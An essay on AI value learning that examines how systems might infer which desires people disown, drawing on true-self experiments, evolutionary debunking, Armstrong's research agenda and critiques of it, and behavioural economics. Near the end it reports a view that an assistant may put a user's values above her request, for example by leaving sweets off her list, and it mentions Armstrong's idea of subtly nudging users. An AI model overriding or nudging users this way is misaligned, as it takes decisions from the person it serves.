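Onlookers may also use their own morals to judge which desires are truly someone's. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) tested this in *Value Judgments and the True Self*. In their first experiment, 130 people read about men who had changed. Some changes were for the better or worse, such as in the men's drinking or treatment of ethnic minorities, and others were neutral, such as in preferring cats or dogs. Participants decided whether each change came from the man's "true self", the deepest part of his being, or his "surface self", the things he had learned from others. They were more likely to credit the true self with changes for the better, by about half a standard deviation.

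The second experiment, with 201 people, compared liberals with conservatives. Conservatives would favour four of its eight changes, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy. Liberals would favour the other four, such as from sexism to a belief in equality. Each group was more inclined to say that a person's true self had emerged when the change fitted the group's own values. The effect was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations for liberals and 0.3 for conservatives.

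Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans, having registered their plans before collecting data. On average, participants credited the true self with 2.7 of four changes for the better, 2.1 of four for the worse and 1.5 of four neutral ones. The political effect was much larger than in the original, as these average ratings on a nine-point scale show:

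| Who judged | Changes liberals favour | Changes conservatives favour |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents (160) | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The effect may be larger partly because Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, whereas everyone in the original experiment had to choose a side. American politics may also have become more divided in the eight years between the experiments.

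Suppose a company trained a model on such ratings to learn which desires belong to a person. If it used the liberals and conservatives in this sample, the changes liberals favour would average 5.92 and the others 5.49. If it had recruited 414 conservatives and 218 liberals, the averages would be 5.76 and 6.03. The model would reach the opposite conclusion about the same people because the mix of raters was different. Balancing the two groups would bring the averages close together, but the model would still have no information about the person whose desires it was classifying.

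Onlookers can also contradict a person who has made his verdict clear. In another case that Newman and colleagues used, a man is attracted to other men but believes that this is wrong. Liberals were more likely to say that the desire was part of his true self, while conservatives were more likely to say that the belief was. A post about Knobe's work on the Uehiro Centre's blog discusses a real man in this position, whose church had taught him to disapprove of his desires. Members of the public mostly think that the desires show who he really is, while most philosophers side with his values. A model trained on the public's answers would therefore endorse a desire that the man disowns. Many people would welcome that, but the model would have failed to match his verdict.

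These experiments did not ask anyone to predict whether a person would disown a desire. An onlooker might think the attraction is part of the man's true self and still know that he wants to be rid of it. A careful designer would therefore ask raters what the person himself would say, not what he is really like. This should help, but perhaps not enough. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) connects the same belief in a good true self with moral bias in judgements that seem more factual, including what a person values and whether he has shown weakness of will.

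Projecting one's own values onto a stranger may be reasonable, since people share many values and a guess needs a starting point. But participants in these experiments had read that the person differed from them in almost every way. If they were guessing at his values, they should have relied less on their own.

Another criticism is that the idea of a true self is specific to the modern West. A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* makes this claim, and argues that for a long time people's true selves were their social roles and duties. Another contributor, in Cognition and Culture's *Is there really no such thing as the true self?*, reads the evidence as showing that the idea is found across cultures. If the first contributor is right, raters in some places might not understand the question as these experiments assume.

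The results are also less uniform than the averages suggest. In the replication, 59% of people who read about a boss changing for the worse attributed the change to the boss's true self, compared with 44% of those who read about a boss changing for the better. People were least inclined to attribute the items most like ordinary tastes, such as preferring cats or dogs, to the true self. No participants were asked to judge a craving for sugar. Raters might disagree less about the woman's sweet tooth than about religion, but a rater who thinks dieting is vain could easily see the craving as part of her true self.

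### Whether an evolutionary explanation counts against a taste

Even if a taste's origin does not predict people's verdicts, learning about it might give them a reason to change those verdicts. Evolutionary debunking arguments try to show that we lose our justification for a value once we know how it evolved. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the idea with someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that a pill designed to produce this belief caused it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has any grounds for it. Debunking arguments treat natural selection like the pill, because it shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

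Dale and Saad argue that AI designers must deal with such arguments, though they do not claim that the arguments succeed. An argument can reasonably lower people's confidence in a value without refuting it, and a highly capable AI system will probably be able to construct such arguments however carefully its makers try to prevent it.

A system could also learn the wrong lesson from a good argument. In one example, an AI system correctly learns to reject prejudice against other species, on the grounds that it comes from tribal instincts. It then applies the same reasoning to the importance of friends and family. Rejecting the craving for sweets could similarly lead a system to reject music.

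The best reply is that tastes, unlike the belief about baobabs, cannot be true or false. The woman's love of music is not a claim about anything. If humans had evolved like cats, which cannot taste sugar, nobody would crave sweets, but that does not make her craving a mistake. Dale and Saad argue similarly that nobody can debunk table manners by showing that they would differ if people's attitudes did, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are.

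This reply seems right about tastes that involve no beliefs, but some tastes do involve them. If the woman thinks that craving sugar means her body needs it, the evolutionary explanation gives her good reason to doubt this. She might then think less of the craving.

Dale and Saad also point out that evolutionary facts can matter even if everything depends on people's attitudes, because learning those facts may change the attitudes. They imagine a person who believes that wasting food is always wrong, but whom certain facts about evolution would lead to give up this belief after reflecting on full information. If morality depends on such reflection, those facts count against the belief. The woman's case is similar if reading about the sweet tooth would lead her to disown it. Or she may want a system to take such arguments into account, and then a system that follows her preferences has to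 do so.

An evolutionary explanation should count against a taste only if the person who has the taste would let it count. A system that applied the explanation to everyone would be imposing a philosophical opinion on them. It would also have to apply that opinion consistently. The woman's wish to lose her craving may come partly from caring how others see her, which probably has an evolutionary history too. Anyone who discounted the craving because it evolved would have to explain why the wish shouldn't be discounted for the same reason.

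Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err towards changing their values too little in response to debunking arguments, because a wrong response could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous system safe. They are writing about very powerful systems, and they accept that there may be nothing wrong with giving a personal assistant its user's preferences if it can significantly affect only that user. Their caution still makes sense for a shopping or music service. The woman will see and complain about sweets that a service wrongly keeps ordering, but she may not notice if it wrongly stops suggesting concerts.

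### A feasible test (author's proposal)

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a model can predict which desires a given person disowns. Khambatta and colleagues came closest when they predicted how much people would ideally want to read particular articles, but a low ideal score for an article doesn't show that the person disowns the taste behind it. The systems that learn from users' edits were judged by how well they predicted choices.

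A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could recruit 600 adults and give each a list of 60 desires. The list should mix tastes that probably evolved with clearly learned ones, include some that harm nobody, and present a few in more than one situation, such as fear on an aeroplane and on a roller coaster. For each desire, participants would imagine an AI system that arranges part of their lives, and choose whether it should try to satisfy the desire, satisfy it up to a point or give it no weight. The instructions would stress that nobody the participants know will see their answers. A separate question would ask whether they would take a pill that removed the desire, because the two answers can differ.

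The system would see 40 of each person's verdicts and predict the other 20. Verdicts on similar desires would have to go in the same group, because predicting a person's verdict on wanting biscuits shows little if the system has already seen their verdict on wanting chocolate. A harder version would withhold all of a person's verdicts and give the system only their choices, their ratings and a short interview about other matters.

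Its accuracy would mean little without simple rules to compare it with:

| Simple rule | How it predicts | If the system does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Always keep | Everyone keeps every desire | It cannot find disowned desires |
| Majority verdict | Each person agrees with most other participants | It has learned what people generally think, not what this person thinks |
| Rated harm | People discard whatever outsiders rate as harmful | It has learned which desires cause trouble |
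| Personal strictness | Each person discards her usual share of desires, starting with those that most others discard | It knows how strict she is, but not what she is strict about |
| Evolutionary origin | People discard whatever biologists rate as probably evolved | It has learned nothing useful about verdicts |

Always predicting the majority verdict would probably be hard to beat. Suppose that, of 100 people, 95 keep their love of music, 90 keep their fondness for pets, 60 discard their craving for sweets and 55 discard their enjoyment of gossip. Predicting the majority verdict would be right in 75% of cases without any knowledge of the individuals. On sweets and gossip alone, it would be right in only 57.5%, so researchers should report results on such divisive desires separately. They should not score the system only on people who disagree with the majority, because a system that always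 contradicted the majority would then score 100%.

Researchers testing the method should count the desires it wrongly discards separately from those it wrongly keeps. If people keep 85% of their desires, a system that predicts they keep all of them will be 85% accurate. Wrongly discarding a desire may matter more to people than wrongly keeping one, and researchers could ask participants how much they would mind each.

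People will not always give the same verdict twice. Asking the same questions two weeks later would show how stable the verdicts are and therefore how accurately any system could predict them. For example, if people repeat a keep-or-discard verdict 85% of the time and the changes are random slips, even a system that knew their settled views perfectly would match a single answer only about 92% of the time. Varying the wording at random would show how much of the instability comes from how the question is phrased.

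Researchers could use the same data to compare Armstrong's rules. Each rule produces weights, so they would need a cut-off, such as treating a desire as discarded when meta-preferences reduce its weight by more than half. With this cut-off, a single pass from top to bottom predicts that the woman discards her craving for sweets, while averaging over all orders predicts that she keeps it, so her verdict would favour one of the two rules. Researchers should also test an ordinary statistical model given the same information. If it predicted just as well, the rules might still be useful for deciding how much a desire should count, but not for predicting which desires people disown.

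Two additions would test the other claims about evolved tastes. After giving their own verdicts, some participants could read a stranger's interview and predict his verdicts. If their mistakes leaned towards their own verdicts, training a system on onlookers' labels would be risky, even if the onlookers had been asked what the person himself would say. Before the second round, half of the participants could also read a short, accurate account of how some of the tastes on their list probably evolved. If they changed their verdicts on those tastes more often than the other half did, that would be a reason to have a system ask people whether a taste's history matters to them.

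## Which conflicts the designer settles

Learning meta-preferences is appealing because it would let the woman decide for herself what happens to her craving for sweets, but somebody must first write a method for finding and weighing those meta-preferences. In his 2019 research plan, Armstrong sets out most of the choices such a method involves and accepts that some of them are arbitrary. Few designers are so open about their choices. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in.

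| What the designer decides | Armstrong's choice | Can her meta-preferences change it? |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a preference | Comparisons in her mental models | No |
| Which questions the system may ask | Short ones, within a short period | No |
| How far to discount unfamiliar cases | Less weight for extreme situations | Partly |
| How to combine weights | Add them, or use a smooth minimum for identity preferences | Yes, but the designer's method weighs her opinion |
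| What form the result takes | One utility function | No |

### What her meta-preferences can change

The comparisons in a person's head count as preferences only because Armstrong chose to treat them that way. A man might object that his passing thoughts do not matter and that only what he does for others shows what he wants. The system would record this objection as another meta-preference and might give many of his thoughts less weight, but it would still look for his preferences among his thoughts.

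The designer also decides whether a want is an end in itself or a means to something else. In one of Armstrong's examples, someone wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. If he is wrong, the system keeps his wishes for happiness and respect and steers him away from the person. He may be grateful, but he may also be in love and have mentioned happiness only because somebody asked for a reason. Armstrong observes that people do not distinguish well between means and ends.

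The restriction to short questions holds even if a person wishes to follow long arguments. Armstrong is less definite about how long a period the questions should cover. A very short period gives too much influence to momentary urges, and a longer one allows more drift and manipulation. A woman on the second day of a diet may fiercely disown her desire for sweets, though her average view over the year is mild. She may have an opinion about when she is most sensible, but the system would learn that opinion from the period the designer picked.

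A person's meta-preferences have more influence over unfamiliar cases. Suppose a religious woman's hope of heaven has a weight of 90 and her love of staying in bed on Sundays has a weight of 45. If the designer cuts the weight of preferences about extreme situations by two-thirds, her hope falls to 30 and her automated alarm lets her sleep through church. But she also believes, with a weight of 40, that her faith should come before her comforts. If this belief's endorsement of her hope is 0.8, it adds 32 (0.8 × 40) to the hope's weight, which rises to 62, and the alarm wakes her. The designer must then decide whether the belief also concerns an extreme situation. If it does, its weight falls to about 13, her hope reaches only about 41, and the alarm lets her sleep.

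Armstrong gives people the most say over how to combine their preferences. He compares his starting rules to a person's sketch of four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, from which an AI system designs the rest of a racing car. But the starting rules also determine how much a person's opinion of them counts. Suppose the default method averages over all orders, which leaves the woman's craving at 44. She favours strict precedence, which would reduce the craving to 0, and her preference for it has a weight of 40. The system mixes the two results in proportion to their weights. If the designer gives the default a weight of 60, the craving ends at about 26, below her health reason of 30, so the shopping service leaves sweets off the list. If the default has a weight of 100, the craving ends at about 31 and the service orders them. Armstrong acknowledges that the weight a meta-preference needs to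 seriously change the method is somewhat arbitrary.

Armstrong wants the result to be a utility function because such functions tend to stay the same when a system modifies itself, and because designers can easily move them between systems. He also expects human preferences to become fixed before long, and would rather start from something stable than let them drift until they settle. A person who wants to keep changing may not like this. He considers letting her values become less selfish over time on a set schedule, but thinks this would be a cheat, because everyone would already know where she would end up. He concludes that designers would probably have to build in room for real moral change, since the method would not produce it.

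### An adequate result

Armstrong defends these choices by arguing that there is no exactly right answer. He doubts that people already have a utility function to discover, and he points out that those who believe in one have no effective method for finding it. Different methods would construct different functions for the same person, and he hopes that all of these functions would be acceptable.

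Armstrong relies mainly on strong preferences to prevent disasters. A system that combined someone's wishes about autonomy, pain and personal growth might extrapolate so badly that it concluded everyone should die. Nearly everyone has a strong preference against that, and including it pushes the result away from that conclusion. In another example, a system ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. He argues that if people can easily predict that hardly anyone would accept total loneliness, a very intelligent system will predict it too.

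A reader objected that the method for computing preferences was supposed to be separate from the AI system, so the system's intelligence couldn't make up for a bad method. Armstrong replied that this argument was about approximation, and that if the ideal method is sound, an intelligent system should still avoid disasters even if it can follow the method only roughly.

This defence is reasonable for disasters, because the preferences against them are strong and face little opposition. If a wish to stay alive has a weight of 100 and nothing against it has a weight above 5, the designer could halve or average that weight without changing the outcome. Conflicts over tastes are much closer. The woman feels torn about sweets because her reasons on each side are similarly strong, which is also why Armstrong's rules give different answers about whether to order them. A result can therefore be adequate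 in his sense and still get her verdict on sweets wrong.

Small errors could also add up. Suppose she has 50 close conflicts between comfort and discipline, and the designer's rule leans slightly towards discipline in all of them. No single decision would conflict with a strong preference, but together they could give her a more austere life than she wanted. Armstrong expects a very rich future to make compromise easier, because satisfying a weak preference would take only a tiny share of its resources. That would help if her desires were competing for money or time, but it wouldn't help her decide whether she wants to go on craving sweets.

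Armstrong warns that designers should either let a person's opinions about the method change it automatically or be aware that they are overriding those opinions with their own judgement. He thinks overriding them may be inevitable, since most people have not thought deeply about how to combine preferences. But if the woman has no opinion about averaging, the designer is filling a gap rather than overriding her, and could fill it by asking her about cases instead of formulas. For example, she could easily say whether unwanted sweets or a birthday without sweets would annoy her more.

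### Terrible meta-preferences

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worried that the method might give people too much say. He takes seriously moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. In an exchange with Armstrong, he wrote that many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Others have meta-preferences that would lead them to different values, so if moral realism is true, they cannot all be right. He would worry less about a system that learned from someone like the philosopher William MacAskill.

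Dai hopes that people will one day agree on how to do philosophy, much as they now agree on how to do mathematics. He fears that before then, competition to build powerful AI could lead somebody to adopt a scheme like Armstrong's and permanently lock in people's values, including their mistakes. This matters little for a shopping service, where the woman can change her settings next month, but much more for the very powerful systems Armstrong had in mind.

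Armstrong replied that where meta-preferences were terrible, he would give more weight to the preferences. But somebody has to decide which meta-preferences are terrible. Suppose a man's attraction to other men has a weight of 60, and he fully disowns it with a weight of 70 because of how his parents raised him. In a single pass from top to bottom, his attraction would end at 0. If the designer halves the weight of the meta-preference, it ends at 25, which many people would prefer. But if another man disowns a racist instinct with the same weights, halving his meta-preference also leaves the instinct at 25, although he wanted the system to ignore it.

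To help the first man without encouraging the second man's prejudice, the designer has to judge what each man believes. The experiments on the true self suggest that people tend to base such judgements on their own values, and designers probably do too.

Armstrong also mentioned wanting to avoid meta-preferences that are confident but ignorant, which could be a fairer test. If the first man disowns his attraction because he thinks it is a disease, he is mistaken, and the system can discount his meta-preference as it would any preference based on a factual error. But if he disowns it because he thinks God forbids it, the designer cannot call him ignorant without taking sides in a religious dispute.

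Elsewhere, Armstrong says that his method should correct people's factual mistakes but not their characters, so a selfish or bigoted person would get a selfish or bigoted utility function. A designer who discounts a meta-preference because it is terrible, and not because it depends on a mistake, goes beyond this and applies their own judgment. That may be the right thing to do, and Dai would probably accept it, since he thinks that if moral realism is true, somebody will have to protect people from their own bad ways of doing philosophy.

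### Nothing left to check against

Steiner thinks the designer's role is even larger. In a comment on Armstrong's plan, he pointed out that people are "clusters of atoms" and have preferences only under some way of modelling them. Once a designer has chosen the model and the learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" for the system to check its answer against. He thinks the aim was always to model people as they want to be modelled. He found this liberating, though he joked that starting every explanation by telling people they had no actual preferences would be a public relations problem. Armstrong largely agreed.

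This seems right about the utility function as a whole. Nobody could check whether the woman's love of music has a weight of 76 or 92. But she has opinions about her own desires, and researchers can compare those with a system's predictions. If the system predicts that she would gladly lose her taste for gossip and she says she would hate to, it is wrong about something, even if her answer depends partly on how they asked.

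Steiner's *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019) also doubts that people are good sources on how to combine their preferences. He writes that what they say about this would often be disastrous if a system implemented it, so each extra step of such reasoning makes him trust the system less. For example, a man might say after a bad week that his feelings should never count against his duties. His friends would not take him literally, because they know he talks like this when he is tired. A system that made the remark part of its method would apply it to thousands of decisions he was not thinking about. Steiner thinks Armstrong's scheme is vulnerable to this because it collects judgements one at a time, without a model of the whole person to make them consistent.

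He also objects that too many parts of the scheme are designed by hand. Researchers in image recognition spent years designing features by hand, then had far more success with large models that learned their own. He suspects the same will happen in value learning, though he admits that nobody yet knows enough about its raw materials to design it well.

A reader proposed that the system find cases where plausible interpretations of a person conflict and ask the person about them. Steiner objected that people give contradictory answers about unfamiliar situations, sometimes with great confidence. His objection is stronger for questions about the distant future than about sweets. If the system cannot tell whether the woman objects to sugar or to being ruled by a craving, it could usefully ask whether she would mind craving a sweet that did her no harm.

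A large model would not remove the designer's choices. Steiner acknowledges that data never fully determine how a system should generalise, and that people have to decide the rest, even if their decisions end up hidden inside the algorithm. An advantage of Armstrong's hand-designed rules is that critics can see what he chose and argue with it.

### When she rejects the answer

Suppose a system tells the woman that she really wants fewer sweets, more music and slightly less of her sister's company. Armstrong expects people to answer "no!" almost inevitably. He compares their dislike of imposed values to a preference for rejecting any utility function such a method computes, and he thinks nearly everyone has this preference to a small degree. Including it in the calculation is awkward because the resulting utility function would then give some weight to rejecting itself. Armstrong leaves such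 loops out of his standard method and says it is not at all clear what would happen if they were included.

Armstrong suggests that people may object to how the answer was reached rather than to the answer itself. A chess player who wants to win by a clever attack may take little pleasure in a win he gets because his opponent fell ill. Similarly, the woman might have accepted every item if she had reached it herself. Armstrong therefore suggests involving people in the construction by having the system produce a first version and revise it with them. This is a better idea than his suggestion of subtly nudging them towards the answer.

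But the woman may also say no because the system is wrong about her sister. If the designer treats every refusal as contrariness, the system can never learn that it is wrong. Researchers could test how informative refusals are by showing people profiles of their preferences, some accurate and some with several items reversed. They could describe half of the profiles as a computer's conclusions and half as a summary of the person's own answers. If people picked out the reversed items under both descriptions, their refusals would be informative. If they rejected accurate items mainly when the profile was described as a computer's conclusions, Armstrong's explanation would be more plausible.

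The designer also has to decide what the system does when a user rejects its verdict about one of her desires. For ordinary tastes, it could accept her answer on each item, because if she rejects a correct verdict on sweets out of stubbornness, she can reverse her decision later. But if the system overrules a correct objection about her sister, she may permanently lose something she values.

### Preference purification in economics

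Economists have been arguing about what people really want for much longer. Standard economic theory assumes that people have consistent preferences, and economists use it to judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. When psychologists showed that people's choices vary with seemingly irrelevant circumstances, many behavioural economists treated the inconsistencies as mistakes and tried to work out what people would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) call this approach preference purification and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

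In one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second, though both groups could leave with the same things. In another study, workers picked a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon rather than just after lunch, whatever time the snack would arrive. It is hard to see how such differences could be rational, but Infante and colleagues point out that this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, or whether the worker should have the apple.

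They then imagine a customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows precisely how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. If reasoning shows that one is better, he will choose it. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, and then he can't settle the choice by reasoning. He still feels inclined towards whatever is at the front, and he makes no mistake if he takes it. So Joe's choices may vary even without errors, and removing his errors need not reveal a single preference.

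Infante and colleagues conclude that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", with consistent preferences of its own, trapped inside a shell of human psychology. No psychologist has explained how such an agent would think. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two energy companies sell the same product and a customer chooses the more expensive one because the tariffs confused her, it is fair to assume she wanted to pay less.

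Infante and colleagues propose instead that economists admit they are simplifying. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. She can fit a consistent set of preferences to those answers because she needs one to decide, but she shouldn't claim that the patient had these preferences all along. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation, and it is close to what Armstrong says he is doing. On this view, the system should not tell the woman what she "really" wants.

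Meta-preferences give Armstrong a basis, which the economists lack, for choosing between a person's conflicting preferences. If a worker disowns his afternoon appetite for chocolate, he gives his own reason to prefer the choice he makes after lunch, and nobody has to assume that rational people are consistent. But he may disown the appetite only after lunch. In a later response to critics, Sugden argues that people's sense of what matters to them can vary with circumstances, as their choices do. If so, the designer still has to decide which hour's meta-preferences to use.

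### Replies from behavioural economics

According to Sugden, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has replied to this argument that some errors are so obvious and so harmful that it is wrong to wait for a definition of error. This is persuasive for confusing energy tariffs but less so for cream cake. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended purification, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *'On the Econ within'* that his defence also assumes an inner rational agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to avoid such an agent by appealing to how a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons, but it acknowledges that purification still faces two serious challenges.

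The economist Douglas Bernheim gives a more detailed reply, which is to correct only errors of fact or logic and leave alone what he calls direct judgements, such as how much someone likes apples. In his example, Norma chooses a yellow box because she thinks she remembers bananas in it, but it contains pears. If she had looked, she would have chosen the red box of apples, so the red box is better for her. Even Sugden has little objection in this case.

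Their real disagreement is over compound interest. In an experiment Bernheim helped run, people valued the same investment described in two ways, once by its final payout and once by its rate of return. For example, $100 invested for 20 years at 6% grows to about $321, but someone who forgets that interest earns interest would expect $220. Bernheim and his colleagues concluded that people who misunderstand compound interest are likely to make mistakes when they see only the rate.

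Sugden replies that payouts and rates are equally correct ways to describe an investment. He doubts that ordinary people first work out the payout and then decide what it is worth to them, so a researcher may be unable to separate a factual error from a judgement of value. Bernheim suggests checking what information people would pay for. If they would pay to learn the payout when they know the rate, but not to learn the rate when they know the payout, they probably care about the payout rather than the rate.

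Bernheim's distinction is useful for a system that learns meta-preferences because it limits what the designer may correct. The system may correct the woman's false beliefs about sugar. If she knows the facts and still likes having the craving, her liking it is a direct judgement, and the system should leave it alone.

Thoma (2020) also defends the approach Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, but on different grounds. As Sugden describes her view, people's underlying preferences are those they would reach by reasoning well from what matters to them now, without changing their fundamental interests. He objects that what matters to them now may not be consistent either. If the woman cares more about pleasure on Saturdays and more about health on Mondays, reasoning well would lead her to different conclusions on the two days, and somebody would still have to choose which day's conclusion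 to use.

### The reasons behind a preference

All these methods start from preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so a system that learns only preferences will lack the information to extend them to new cases. Two women might both disown a craving for sweets with a weight of 40, one because sugar is bad for her teeth and the other because she hates being ruled by an appetite. If a harmless sweetener came on the market, the first might welcome her craving back, but the second would still disown hers. A system that stored only the weights would predict the same verdict for both.

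Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as health or friendship. She then compares the results as far as she can, in a way that depends on the situation, and finally she decides. At a wedding, the woman might give more weight to sharing in the celebration than she would in a supermarket. A system that modelled her this way could keep the same estimate of how much she cares about her health and still predict that she would accept the cake.

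Sometimes a person cannot rank two options. One example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may prefer neither option and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, adding $10 to one would make the person prefer it, and it would not. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

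The woman's conflict between discipline and spontaneity may be of this kind. If a system has to produce a single utility function, it will resolve the conflict somehow, and may then steadily arrange her life to favour one side before she has made up her mind. A system that could record that she has no preference yet could leave the question to her.

Armstrong fears that agents without utility functions are unstable, and that events will push them towards having one. A common argument is that other people could exploit such agents. Suppose the woman has a good seat at a concert and cannot compare going with spending a weekend at her sister's. She might swap the seat for the weekend, and then the weekend for a worse seat at the same concert. Each swap seems permissible, but she ends up with a worse seat than she started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that she only needs a rule against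 accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up. She would then refuse the worse seat without ever having to decide how the concert compares with the weekend. This addresses the worry about exploitation, but not Armstrong's point that designers can easily move a utility function from one system to another.

Their approach also requires designers to make assumptions. To infer what people want from imperfect behaviour, they suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and treating decisions that took longer as better evidence. This would often be reasonable, and it might help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But it would give less weight to the retired accountant's impulsive decisions, which are the ones he is happiest with.

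Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards that suit its role, rather than simply aim to satisfy its user's preferences. For a general assistant, those are the standards of a good assistant. A good assistant is unsure what its user wants, helps her think about a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and gives her values room to change without manipulating them. It may also put her values ahead of an immediate request, and refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in these standards to negotiate them, which would take some decisions away from the designer but not necessarily give them to the user. If the parties agreed that a good assistant protects its user's health, a shopping service might leave sweets off the list of someone who had never disowned the desire for them.
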